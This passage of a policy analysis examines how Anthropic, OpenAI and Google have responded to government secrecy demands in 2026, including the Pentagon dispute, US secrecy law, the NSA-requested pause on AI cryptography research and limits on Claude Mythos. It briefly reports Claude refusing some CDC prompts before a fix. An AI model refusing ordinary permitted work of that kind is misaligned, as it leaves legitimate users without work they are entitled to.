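This fear has some basis even though Anthropic has no off switch. Training can make a model refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Other labs also train their models to refuse some requests, so the worry is a reason to test every lab's models before a war, not only Anthropic's.

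Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, her two colleagues had questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

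### What the refusal cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are a plaintiff's figures, and they assume the full effect of the bans, which Lin blocked after a month. Some of the harm was immediate. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had since risen, which Lin attributed to her order blocking the bans.

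Even so, Anthropic refused after Hegseth had told it what would happen if it did, and before any court had protected it. It took a serious commercial risk to resist state direction over how the government could use its model. This is good evidence that its national-security language did not mean it would accept whatever the national security agencies wanted.

However, the department was not asking Anthropic to keep a discovery secret. Anthropic had already accepted the secrecy that comes with classified work, including being unable to see how the department used Claude. A company could, without contradiction, refuse to help with surveillance but obey, and perhaps even welcome, an order not to publish a dangerous finding.

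### Where the case stands

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Such power would matter to every lab that sells to the military, because any of them might refuse a term. Technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court for much the same reason.

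In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written on November 20, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree. In three major cases since 2018, it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. Until the full court acts, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and with military contractors on work unrelated to the department.

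## What have the labs said about secrecy imposed by the state?

The labs have said much less about what they would do if the government told them to keep a model or a finding secret than about how the military could use their models, which was the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. None of the three raised the possibility of such an order in its March 2025 submission, though all of them wrote about milder kinds of secrecy. Some of their leaders have since talked about nationalization.

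The table lists degrees of secrecy from mildest to most severe, because a lab can want one and fear another. "Nothing" means the lab said nothing about that degree in its submissions or, for Anthropic, in Amodei's June 2026 essay.

| Degree of secrecy | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its own trade secrets | Nothing direct | Wants labs to share more about testing and security | Opposes rules that would reveal trade secrets |
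| The state helps to guard them | Wants "strong protections" for information it shares | Wants intelligence, clearances and, since 2026, mandatory security standards | Wants threat sharing and joint research |
| Company and state agree to withhold a finding | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The state asks for a delay | Offers voluntary testing; nothing on delay | Goes further and wants the state to be able to block a release | Wants voluntary evaluations; nothing on delay |
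| The state orders secrecy by law | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The state moves the work into classified facilities or takes it over | Wants classified projects; Altman has mused about a government project | Amodei would not entrust AI fully to governments or to companies | Wants agencies to use more commercial, unclassified computing; Hassabis favors a "CERN for AGI" |

### Secrets the labs want to keep

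Google opposes broad disclosure rules partly on security grounds. It told OSTP that such rules could give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. But a description of a model's weak points would help an attacker just as much if the company published it by choice, so the same argument would also support a government order to leave something out of a technical report. Google didn't argue for such orders. It objected only to mandated disclosures, a position that lets the company decide what to publish.

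Anthropic wanted labs to share more about how they develop, test and protect their models because, it said, the federal government needs the information. A lab could meet that need by briefing officials in private. Amodei was clearer in his June 2026 plan that the public should see the results. Even so, the version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that he linked to in his September essay is redacted.

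Lehane asked for "strong protections for any company information shared" with the government, but didn't say whom OpenAI wanted to keep from seeing it. The Freedom of Information Act already lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public, so he probably wanted stronger protection than that. One precedent, a 2002 law on critical infrastructure, bars agencies from releasing certain information that companies volunteer and limits its use in civil lawsuits. A similar law for AI would encourage labs to be candid with officials, but it could also make it harder for people harmed by a model to find out what the lab knew.

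Anthropic asked for the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Director of National Intelligence to study "advanced security requirements" for highly agentic models. The study could lead to much stricter secrecy, because both know a lot about secrecy and might well recommend isolated sites, staff with security clearances and limits on publication. Anthropic did not say which of these it would accept. By June 2026 Amodei had accepted that security should be compulsory. He wrote that companies developing advanced AI "must have strong security standards that protect their model weights," and should regularly test their own defenses.

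### Withholding a finding or delaying a model

No lab told OSTP when it would agree to keep a finding quiet at the government's request. Anthropic had some experience with such secrecy, though, because starting in 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a top-secret setting. Anthropic later announced the tests and a classifier it had built with the agency to flag dangerous nuclear questions, but did not publish the sensitive details.

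That agreement was easy to make because Anthropic had nothing to gain from publishing advice on bombs. (Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld details of cryptographic weaknesses in 2026.) A finding about AI itself, such as a way to train a model for a tenth of the usual cost, would be harder to give up. The lab would want to use it, its researchers would want credit for it, and a competitor might find it anyway.

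Lehane offered voluntary testing but did not say whether OpenAI would agree to a delay if a test went badly and officials asked for one. Google wrote that governments should "generally not impose regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models. It was objecting to foreign rules, but it would presumably oppose a domestic checkpoint too.

Amodei's June plan would let the government block a release, but a blocked release would not have to be kept secret, and he wanted the evaluations to be public.

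*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration also finished a voluntary framework for evaluating models by August 1, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc."

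By mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, had called it a de facto licensing system. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought those pages revealed the framework only "very partly."

In 2025, none of the labs had discussed an arrangement in which models may be on sale to everyone while the rules for reviewing them are secret. Their public promises dealt with other subjects. The accord they signed at the White House in September covered internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

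### Nationalization and the "Manhattan Project"

Altman has said the most about a government takeover, and his remarks suggest different views. In 2019 he told a New York Times reporter that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had the level of ambition that OpenAI aspired to. Five years later he rejected the project's secrecy, saying that OpenAI would not be a good neighbor if it were to "build AGI in a basement" while the world knew nothing (Fortune, 2024). He argued that releasing imperfect products early gives society time to react.

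In early 2026, Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project." Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* notes that he may not think this likely, and quotes him as calling a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important." According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Altman also speculated about the government nationalizing AI companies and said he didn't know what would happen.

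These views are compatible, because a government project need not be secret. NASA, for example, broadcast the first Moon landing live on television. But Altman did not say whether the project he had in mind would be secret. If it were, it would be the kind of secret development he had warned about, but owned by the government.

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI are often just as vague. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A year later Trump compared his Genesis Mission, which uses AI and the national laboratories to speed up science, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed up to work with it. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were building. The Genesis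 Mission requires no comparable secrecy from the labs, so joining it is not evidence that they would accept wartime secrecy.

Amodei was the most explicit about the dangers of state control. He worried that AI would soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies," and wanted checks on both. He also warned that someone could use AI to seize power quickly or in secret, a danger that a hidden government project would make worse. But in the same essay he wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need more aggressive rules. He also wanted a coalition of democracies to build classified computing power. Anthropic had told OSTP in 2025 that powerful AI should "be treated as a critical national asset." Officials who took these statements literally could justify a great deal of secrecy, and Amodei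 has not said how much he would accept.

Google said nothing to OSTP about nationalization. Its one relevant request was for national security agencies to make more use of commercial, unclassified storage and computing, which would put more government work on Google's machines rather than move Google's work into secure government facilities. Hassabis has suggested an international research center for AGI modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so his model is very different from the Manhattan Project.

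Much of the 2026 debate about nationalization was about money. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Sacks warned against nationalization the next day (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). OpenAI itself had discussed giving the government a stake of about 5 percent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Exploring ChatGPT's *OpenAI’s Bizarre Master Plan*. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the stake would have been worth about $43 billion.

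A 5 percent shareholder cannot order a company to keep secrets. If anything, public ownership on these terms works against secrecy, because the government would earn more when OpenAI sold more. The same is true of Altman's November 2025 suggestion that governments build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits, reported in The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. The government could control what a lab publishes without owning any shares, and the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sensibly points out that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

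### What legal powers does the government have?

No American law lets officials declare a private company's AI research secret simply because it is dangerous. They would have to adapt a power that Congress or a president created for something else.

The classification rules in Executive Order 13526 of 2009 do not normally apply to a lab's own research, but they do apply to the government's test results, even when the model is private. If the NSA found that a new model could shut down a power grid, it could classify that finding, and a lab employee with a security clearance who read the report could not repeat it. The lab could still publish the same fact if its own staff had discovered it independently, though it might have trouble proving that they had.

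The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private research. If a defense agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years, while one who obeys can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. But the law covers only inventions in patent applications, and labs mostly protect their weights and training methods as trade secrets. Google told OSTP that it is among the American companies that hold many AI patents, which makes it more exposed to the law than the other two labs.

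Secrecy law is strictest for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever came up with it, a rule lawyers call "born secret." A model that could explain how to design a warhead might therefore produce Restricted Data, and a lab that checked for this on its own could be taking a legal risk. This may be one of the "barriers to companies' internal work" on national security that Lehane wanted the government to reduce. The act does not cover AI in general, so Congress would need to pass a new law to make AI research born secret.

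Export controls can apply inside a lab's own offices. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the employee has a green card. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Nvidia over the H20 chip in April 2025. BIS has repealed its controls on model weights, so it would need a new control to use this power on a model. The rules generally exempt published information, so a lab might need a license to explain a method to one Chinese engineer but not to post it online for everyone in China.

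Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get things made, and it contains no general power to forbid publication. The president can use it to put government orders ahead of other customers' and to collect information from companies, which is how Biden required labs to report their safety tests. The government could perhaps order so much of a lab's computing power that the lab had little left for the public, but that would be a clumsy way to keep a secret. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic because he wanted to obtain Claude, not to keep it secret. According to Cassel, Fortune's AI editor called this a kind of "soft nationalization."

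Contract terms are the simplest way for the government to impose secrecy because the company agrees to them. Many government contracts require a supplier to get approval before it publishes anything about the work. The Supreme Court enforced such a promise in Snepp v. United States (1980), when it took away a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. A lab can refuse to sign, but refusing is harder if it needs the government's goodwill to release its next model.

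### What the hydrogen bomb case left undecided

If the government tried to silence a lab, the lab could invoke the First Amendment. The nearest precedent is United States v. Progressive (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The magazine The Progressive planned to print his article. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block its publication.

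American courts very rarely stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But Judge Robert Warren blocked Morland's article in March 1979. He pointed out that the Pentagon Papers were historical while the article was technical, and that the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed courts to issue such orders. He also weighed the damage to free speech if he wrongly stopped the magazine against the risk of contributing to a nuclear war if he wrongly let it publish.

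The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ever decided whether the government can treat privately developed information as born secret.

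The government would probably have a weaker case against an AI lab, because it could not point to a statute like the Atomic Energy Act. The strength of its case would also depend heavily on what it tried to stop. A research paper is plainly speech. Model weights are harder to categorize, since people run them on computers rather than read them. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice in 1999, a panel of appeals judges treated encryption source code as speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion. Selling access to a model looks more like ordinary business, so an order not to sell a model would be easier to defend than an order not to talk about it.

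The case also depended on a magazine that was willing to fight. If a lab agrees to secrecy, or decides that resisting isn't worth it, a court may never hear the constitutional argument. Hansen's letter showed how quickly secrecy can become useless once several people can work out the secret. Frontier labs are only months apart, so an order to one of them might protect a discovery for less time than the litigation would take.

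### What would an order cost a lab?

Suppose the government ordered a lab to keep a new model secret for six months. The lab could use the model for its own research, but only staff with clearances could see it, and nobody outside could know it existed.

Lost sales would be the most visible cost. In a hypothetical case where the model would have brought in an extra $1 billion a month and competitors would have matched it after eight months, the lab would lose $6 billion of a possible $8 billion. The loss would be large for any product that goes out of date quickly. A government contract would not make up for it unless it was far bigger than the Defense Department's 2025 agreements, whose $200 million limit equals six days of lost sales in this example. The loss would be smaller if the order covered every lab with a similar model, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

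The restriction on staff could do more lasting damage. Only American citizens can normally hold a clearance. In a lab with 1,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign citizens, the order would shut out those 400 and any of the other 600 still waiting for clearance. Some would leave, possibly for a competitor abroad. Google told OSTP that it was essential for American companies to hire and keep the best AI experts from around the world. An export control would exclude fewer people, since green card holders could keep working.

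Secrecy would also interfere with safety work. In his November essay, Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top," in which a lab publishes its safety methods, other companies adopt them and the public can judge the risks from detailed analyses. A lab could not do this for a model it was forbidden to mention. Evaluators such as METR would also need clearances, and foreign testers, such as the British institute that had examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might have no access at all. Conner lists as an open question whether the administration's framework would stop labs from sharing models with other governments. Secrecy would also undermine Google's plan for "home government" testing, because a country such as France could hardly accept an American test of a model it was not allowed to know about.

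Investors would have to value a company whose best product was secret. Securities rules let a listed company leave classified information out of its public filings, so shareholders might not learn why sales were disappointing. Foreign investment would also be a problem, because a company that does classified work has to show that foreign owners cannot influence it, and funds from the Gulf states have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI seems not to have worried much about this, since Lehane suggested that passing the government's review of foreign ownership should count toward faster approval for federal use.

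### What might a lab gain?

A secrecy order would give a lab some protection. Fewer people would know about the model, so spies would have fewer people to approach, and the government would have a stronger reason to help guard it. If the order covered competitors too, the lab could hold back a dangerous model without fearing that someone else would release one first.

The lab might also get public money. Lehane wanted the government to fund custom models for national security tasks "for which there may be no commercial market," and to secure the computing power for them. A secret model would be an extreme case, with the government as its only customer. The government could pay generously, but it could also bargain hard because it would have no competing buyers.

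The labs' largest gain from secrecy could be protection from competitors. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the companies that have read the administration's framework are the big ones, and the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A startup cannot design a model to pass a test it isn't allowed to see. If the government also required cleared facilities for the most capable models, a new company would need a year or more just to get a clearance, by Lehane's estimate. Secrecy would make this kind of regulatory capture unusually hard to detect, since outsiders could not check whether the rules were reasonable.

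None of the labs has published an estimate of how secrecy would affect it. The following comparison is an inference from their businesses.

| Company | What it would lose | What would soften the loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sales to a huge consumer audience that expects new models | Government-funded classified projects of the kind it requested |
| Anthropic | Published safety research and outside evaluation, as well as sales | Experience with classified networks and a top-secret facility clearance |
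| Google | Access for its many researchers outside the United States | Income from search and advertising, and its own chips and data centers |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Some AI sales | Rocket and satellite income, and long experience of secret government work |
| Developers of open models | Their whole way of distributing a model | Very little |
| Startups without clearances | Access to the frontier, and perhaps to the rules | Very little |

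Startups and developers of open models would probably lose the most. Among the large companies, OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on selling each new model than Google or SpaceX does. Anthropic may be in the worst position of the four as long as the Defense Department keeps Claude out of its systems, because it could suffer all the harms of secrecy without being able to sell to the largest customer for secret work. Google could afford the lost sales most easily, but it would have trouble with the staff rules because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its head, Hassabis, is British. If only American citizens could see a new model, he would need an exemption to see his own lab's work.

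## How did the labs act in 2026 when findings and models were held back?

In 2026 unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI discovered weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government, kept quiet in public for months, and by most accounts stopped this line of research when the NSA asked them to. Anthropic had also decided in April to withhold a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. By June the government was restricting who could use a later version.

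### When did the public hear about the cryptography findings?

The cryptography that keeps bank payments and private messages secret depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics now in use. They named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers.

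The government had known for much longer. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios exclusive, VandeHei (2026) traced the matter to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

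The table lists these private events beside what the public heard. The private column relies on unnamed sources, mostly those cited in VandeHei's account and in a Reuters story that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| When | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Labs tell the NSA and CAISI about their progress | Nothing |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | OpenAI releases more than 300 mathematical results |
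| November | Google pauses; OpenAI tells researchers to stop | Rumors spread that AI has broken a major cipher; on November 30 Anthropic publishes separate papers on lattice cryptography |
| December 2 | Some other companies have had briefings | The NSA warns of "recent discoveries" by AI companies |
| December 3 to 6 | The NSA has sent labs proposed rules for this research | News of the pauses; the labs' joint statement |

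The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that OpenAI's October results had worried some of the world's leading cryptographers. The general risk was therefore public, and outside experts could see it without a leak. But the labs and the government kept secret that AI had already found something.

On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices also said the labs' disclosures did not present "an immediate and widespread threat." Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the NSA's call the same day.

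The two messages are compatible, since a weakness that nobody can exploit yet is still a good reason to begin a replacement that takes years. But they were easy to misread. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went well beyond the NSA's statement, which said only that the discoveries "impact the security" of some systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

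Anthropic and OpenAI issued their statement three days later to calm people. The White House circulated it with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the administration's Super Intelligence Force. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a US official said nobody needed to hoard food.

The companies wrote that they had worked with the government in "close consultation on what to disclose and when." They had restricted access to the findings and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines." Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because an attacker could use them. The case for withholding the dates is weaker, since a rival might learn a little from them about how quickly AI can do this work, but they would mostly help the public judge the companies' claim that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly."

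### Who asked the labs to stop?

The companies did not mention a pause in their statement. The first news of a pause made it look like OpenAI's own decision. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, added that Chen wanted any such work to stay "need-to-know."

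Three days later, on December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. During those three days, the public could not tell whether a company was acting out of its own caution or at the NSA's request.

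On December 6, VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the labs to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The same day, two sources told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused at the NSA's request, and one of the sources said Anthropic had paused in October.

The request is fairly well supported because three news organizations reported it, though all relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people. Only Reuters reported that all three labs complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on December 8 that the agency was disputing the reports of a pause. This doesn't settle whether the NSA made the request, because it could truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI even if it had asked for a halt to one narrow kind of research.

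VandeHei also reported, though no other source confirms it, that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. This would explain why the government wanted the labs to pause the research as well as keep the findings quiet. With secrecy alone, researchers would have kept developing better attacks on encryption, using computers that a capable state could probably break into.

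According to Geo News, the NSA was also considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limiting what commercial users can do with the models, and getting a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them.

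OpenAI's response was mixed. In the joint statement, it and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs." In a podcast released the next day, Altman said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done and "who sees what when." He called encryption something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. A company can accept the government's authority to decide and still argue against a pause, but Altman's tone was much more accommodating than the statement's.

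Anthropic's leaders objected only through the joint statement, but its researchers were apparently less patient. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause applied to cryptography, not to Anthropic's work on its next models, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the setback. Anthropic could still have lost ground in cryptography if Chinese labs kept working on it.

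Non-American staff had a more personal complaint, the other source told Reuters, because the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that major companies and independent experts thought controls on this research would harm national security.

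### Why did Anthropic publish its lattice papers?

On November 30, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers with results from an unreleased Claude model on lattice cryptography. Some of the new post-quantum standards are based on this family of methods. One paper describes a theoretical attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

Publishing was much safer in this case because the attack needs a quantum computer more powerful than any that exists, so nobody could use the paper to read today's messages. Anyone could check the published work, and outside cryptographers quickly did. They found that the attack wasn't practical and didn't affect today's encryption, according to Caputo and colleagues. Johnson noted that the NSA had announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the standards concerned.

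Outsiders could therefore respond to alarm about the lattice papers by citing the papers themselves, but they could say little about the unpublished weaknesses. The comparison suggests that a lab can share code-breaking research while the attack is still impractical, and that doing so gives people who run computer systems better information than rumor does. It isn't a fair test of openness, though, because Anthropic published the less dangerous finding.

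If Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October, either it had finished the lattice work by then or the pause did not cover it. The companies said in their joint statement that the lattice papers were unrelated to the weaknesses they were withholding, but did not say whether the government had seen the papers first. The NSA's proposed rules would presumably have entitled the agency to see them before publication.

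### How did the government come to restrict Claude Mythos?

Anthropic voluntarily limited its first release of Mythos in April 2026 to around 40 organizations because it judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Most of them were using the model to search their own systems for flaws that attackers could exploit. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for this defensive work, also gave government security specialists limited access.

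Anthropic publicly named only 12 of the organizations. About 28 others had a tool that could find weaknesses in widely used software, without the public knowing who they were. One of Axios' sources said the NSA was among them, despite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. The NSA's British counterparts had publicly said they had access through their country's AI Security Institute.

The government used and tested the model at this stage. Axios did not report that officials had asked for the limited release or picked the recipients. By limiting the release, Anthropic gave up sales to other customers. But it also gained excellent publicity from having a model too dangerous to sell, and early access made government agencies and large companies more dependent on Anthropic.

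In June the administration restricted the export of a later version, Mythos 5. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* described this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to an AI model, and said the legal basis was contested. (The Diffusion Rule would have controlled some model weights, but the government never enforced it.) Organizations in allied countries lost access, including Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few outside bodies able to test such a model thoroughly.

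Americans lost access too. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts could no longer use the model, though the agency might still have earlier versions. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* said that the limits applied to Americans abroad and came at very short notice. The administration probably did not intend to cut off NSA analysts, so their loss of access suggests that it acted in a hurry.

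Defence Industry Europe also relayed an unofficial account, from unnamed sources, that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the model and temporarily disable it, and that Anthropic refused. If true, this would be the clearest case of a lab resisting a request to withhold a model, but the account does not establish why Anthropic refused. The company may have thought that defenders needed the model or that the request was political. Some analysts thought the eventual limits were partly political.

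The same month, Altman told staff that OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first because the federal government had asked it to, according to two people who spoke to The Information. He presented this as the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. The plan resembled Anthropic's limited release in April, but Anthropic had made that choice itself.

### Does the NSA block unreleased models?

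VandeHei also reported that the NSA "scrutinizes — and occasionally slows" unreleased models more than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The article compared this in some ways to "a secret regulatory regime."

Axios did not name any rejected model or give a number, reason or source for the claim. Reuters published its own investigation of the NSA on the same day and did not report that the agency had rejected any models, so only Axios has reported the rejections so far.

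Other evidence makes it plausible without confirming it:

- The administration's limits on Mythos 5 fit the description of a model "pulled back," and its request about GPT-5.6 was a way of slowing one. Both show that the government was willing to interfere with releases, but neither shows that the NSA made the decision.
- In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the agency had a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, and that Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part.
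- An executive order told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. According to Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

The government could ask a lab to delay a model because of test results the lab had no right to see. The lab could then hardly fix the problem or argue that the test was wrong. In the letter, the senator made a related point on behalf of outsiders, that open findings help later researchers and the wider field.

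VandeHei gave a practical reason for the NSA's role, arguing that it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack the best models in tests and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. CAISI can publish its evaluations more easily, but publishing them has limited value if CAISI can't find the worst problems. The administration could have had CAISI publish a short summary of the NSA's findings without the dangerous details. VandeHei wrote that it was not entirely clear why officials kept the heavier regulation secret.

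### What did the labs give up?

| Case | Who proposed it | Binding? | What the lab gave up | Did it object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about the cryptography findings | Not known; labs and government settled the terms together | No known order | Full credit for the discovery | No |
| Pause in cryptography research | The NSA, according to most reports | No, though the agency was considering rules | At Anthropic, nearly two months of this research | Anthropic and OpenAI argued against slowing research; Altman accepted the government's authority |
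| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | No | Sales beyond about 40 organizations | Its own decision |
| Mythos 5, June | The administration | Yes | Foreign users and an outside tester | It reportedly refused an earlier request to disable the model |
| GPT-5.6, June | The administration | No | Early sales to the public | No; Altman defended the plan to staff |

Only the limits on Mythos 5 were clearly binding, but the other requests were less voluntary than they look. By October, the Defense Department had banned Anthropic's products after the company refused a contract term, and the administration had restricted the company's best model at short notice. Anthropic therefore had good reason to agree to a request from the NSA, whether or not the agency had the legal power to require it.

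Clayton also put some pressure on the companies in his statement, saying it was critical that they act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord." He was already using a voluntary accord as a standard for judging the labs.

Anthropic may also have agreed with the NSA. It had withheld Mythos Preview in April without being told to because it thought the hacking tool was too dangerous to sell, and it could easily have thought the same of an attack on encryption. Its behavior fits genuine caution and fear of the government about equally well. The labs also had their own interests to protect, since their businesses depend on the same encryption as everyone else's. The silence gave them time to plan, and both now intend to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

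### Did the silence protect the public?

Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell whoever can fix it before they tell the public. Google's researchers, for example, usually give a software maker 90 days. The labs and the government followed the same logic on a larger scale. If they had published in the summer, criminals and foreign states could have started working on an attack while almost every bank and hospital still depended on the weak mathematics. Waiting gave the NSA time to prepare guidance, and eight large companies endorsed the move to stronger standards on the day it came out. VandeHei called the result "smart, proactive thinking."

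This is a strong argument for keeping the methods secret, but a weaker one for saying nothing. The NSA warned the public on December 2 without revealing a method, so officials could in principle have issued a similar warning in October. Waiting put data at risk because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, according to the NSA warning reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Anything a company sent under the old standards that autumn may stay in a foreign archive, and no later upgrade will protect it.

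Two months is a small part of a change that takes years, and officials needed some of that time to check the findings and write guidance. But an organization with very sensitive data could have done a lot in two months, such as sending its most important files by another route. Some companies got more help than others. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on December 2, "Yes, we were briefed on something." *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as advising everyone to assume that two of the most widely used kinds of encryption could be at risk. The advice is useful, but it came from a social media post, and Prince's company sells security services.

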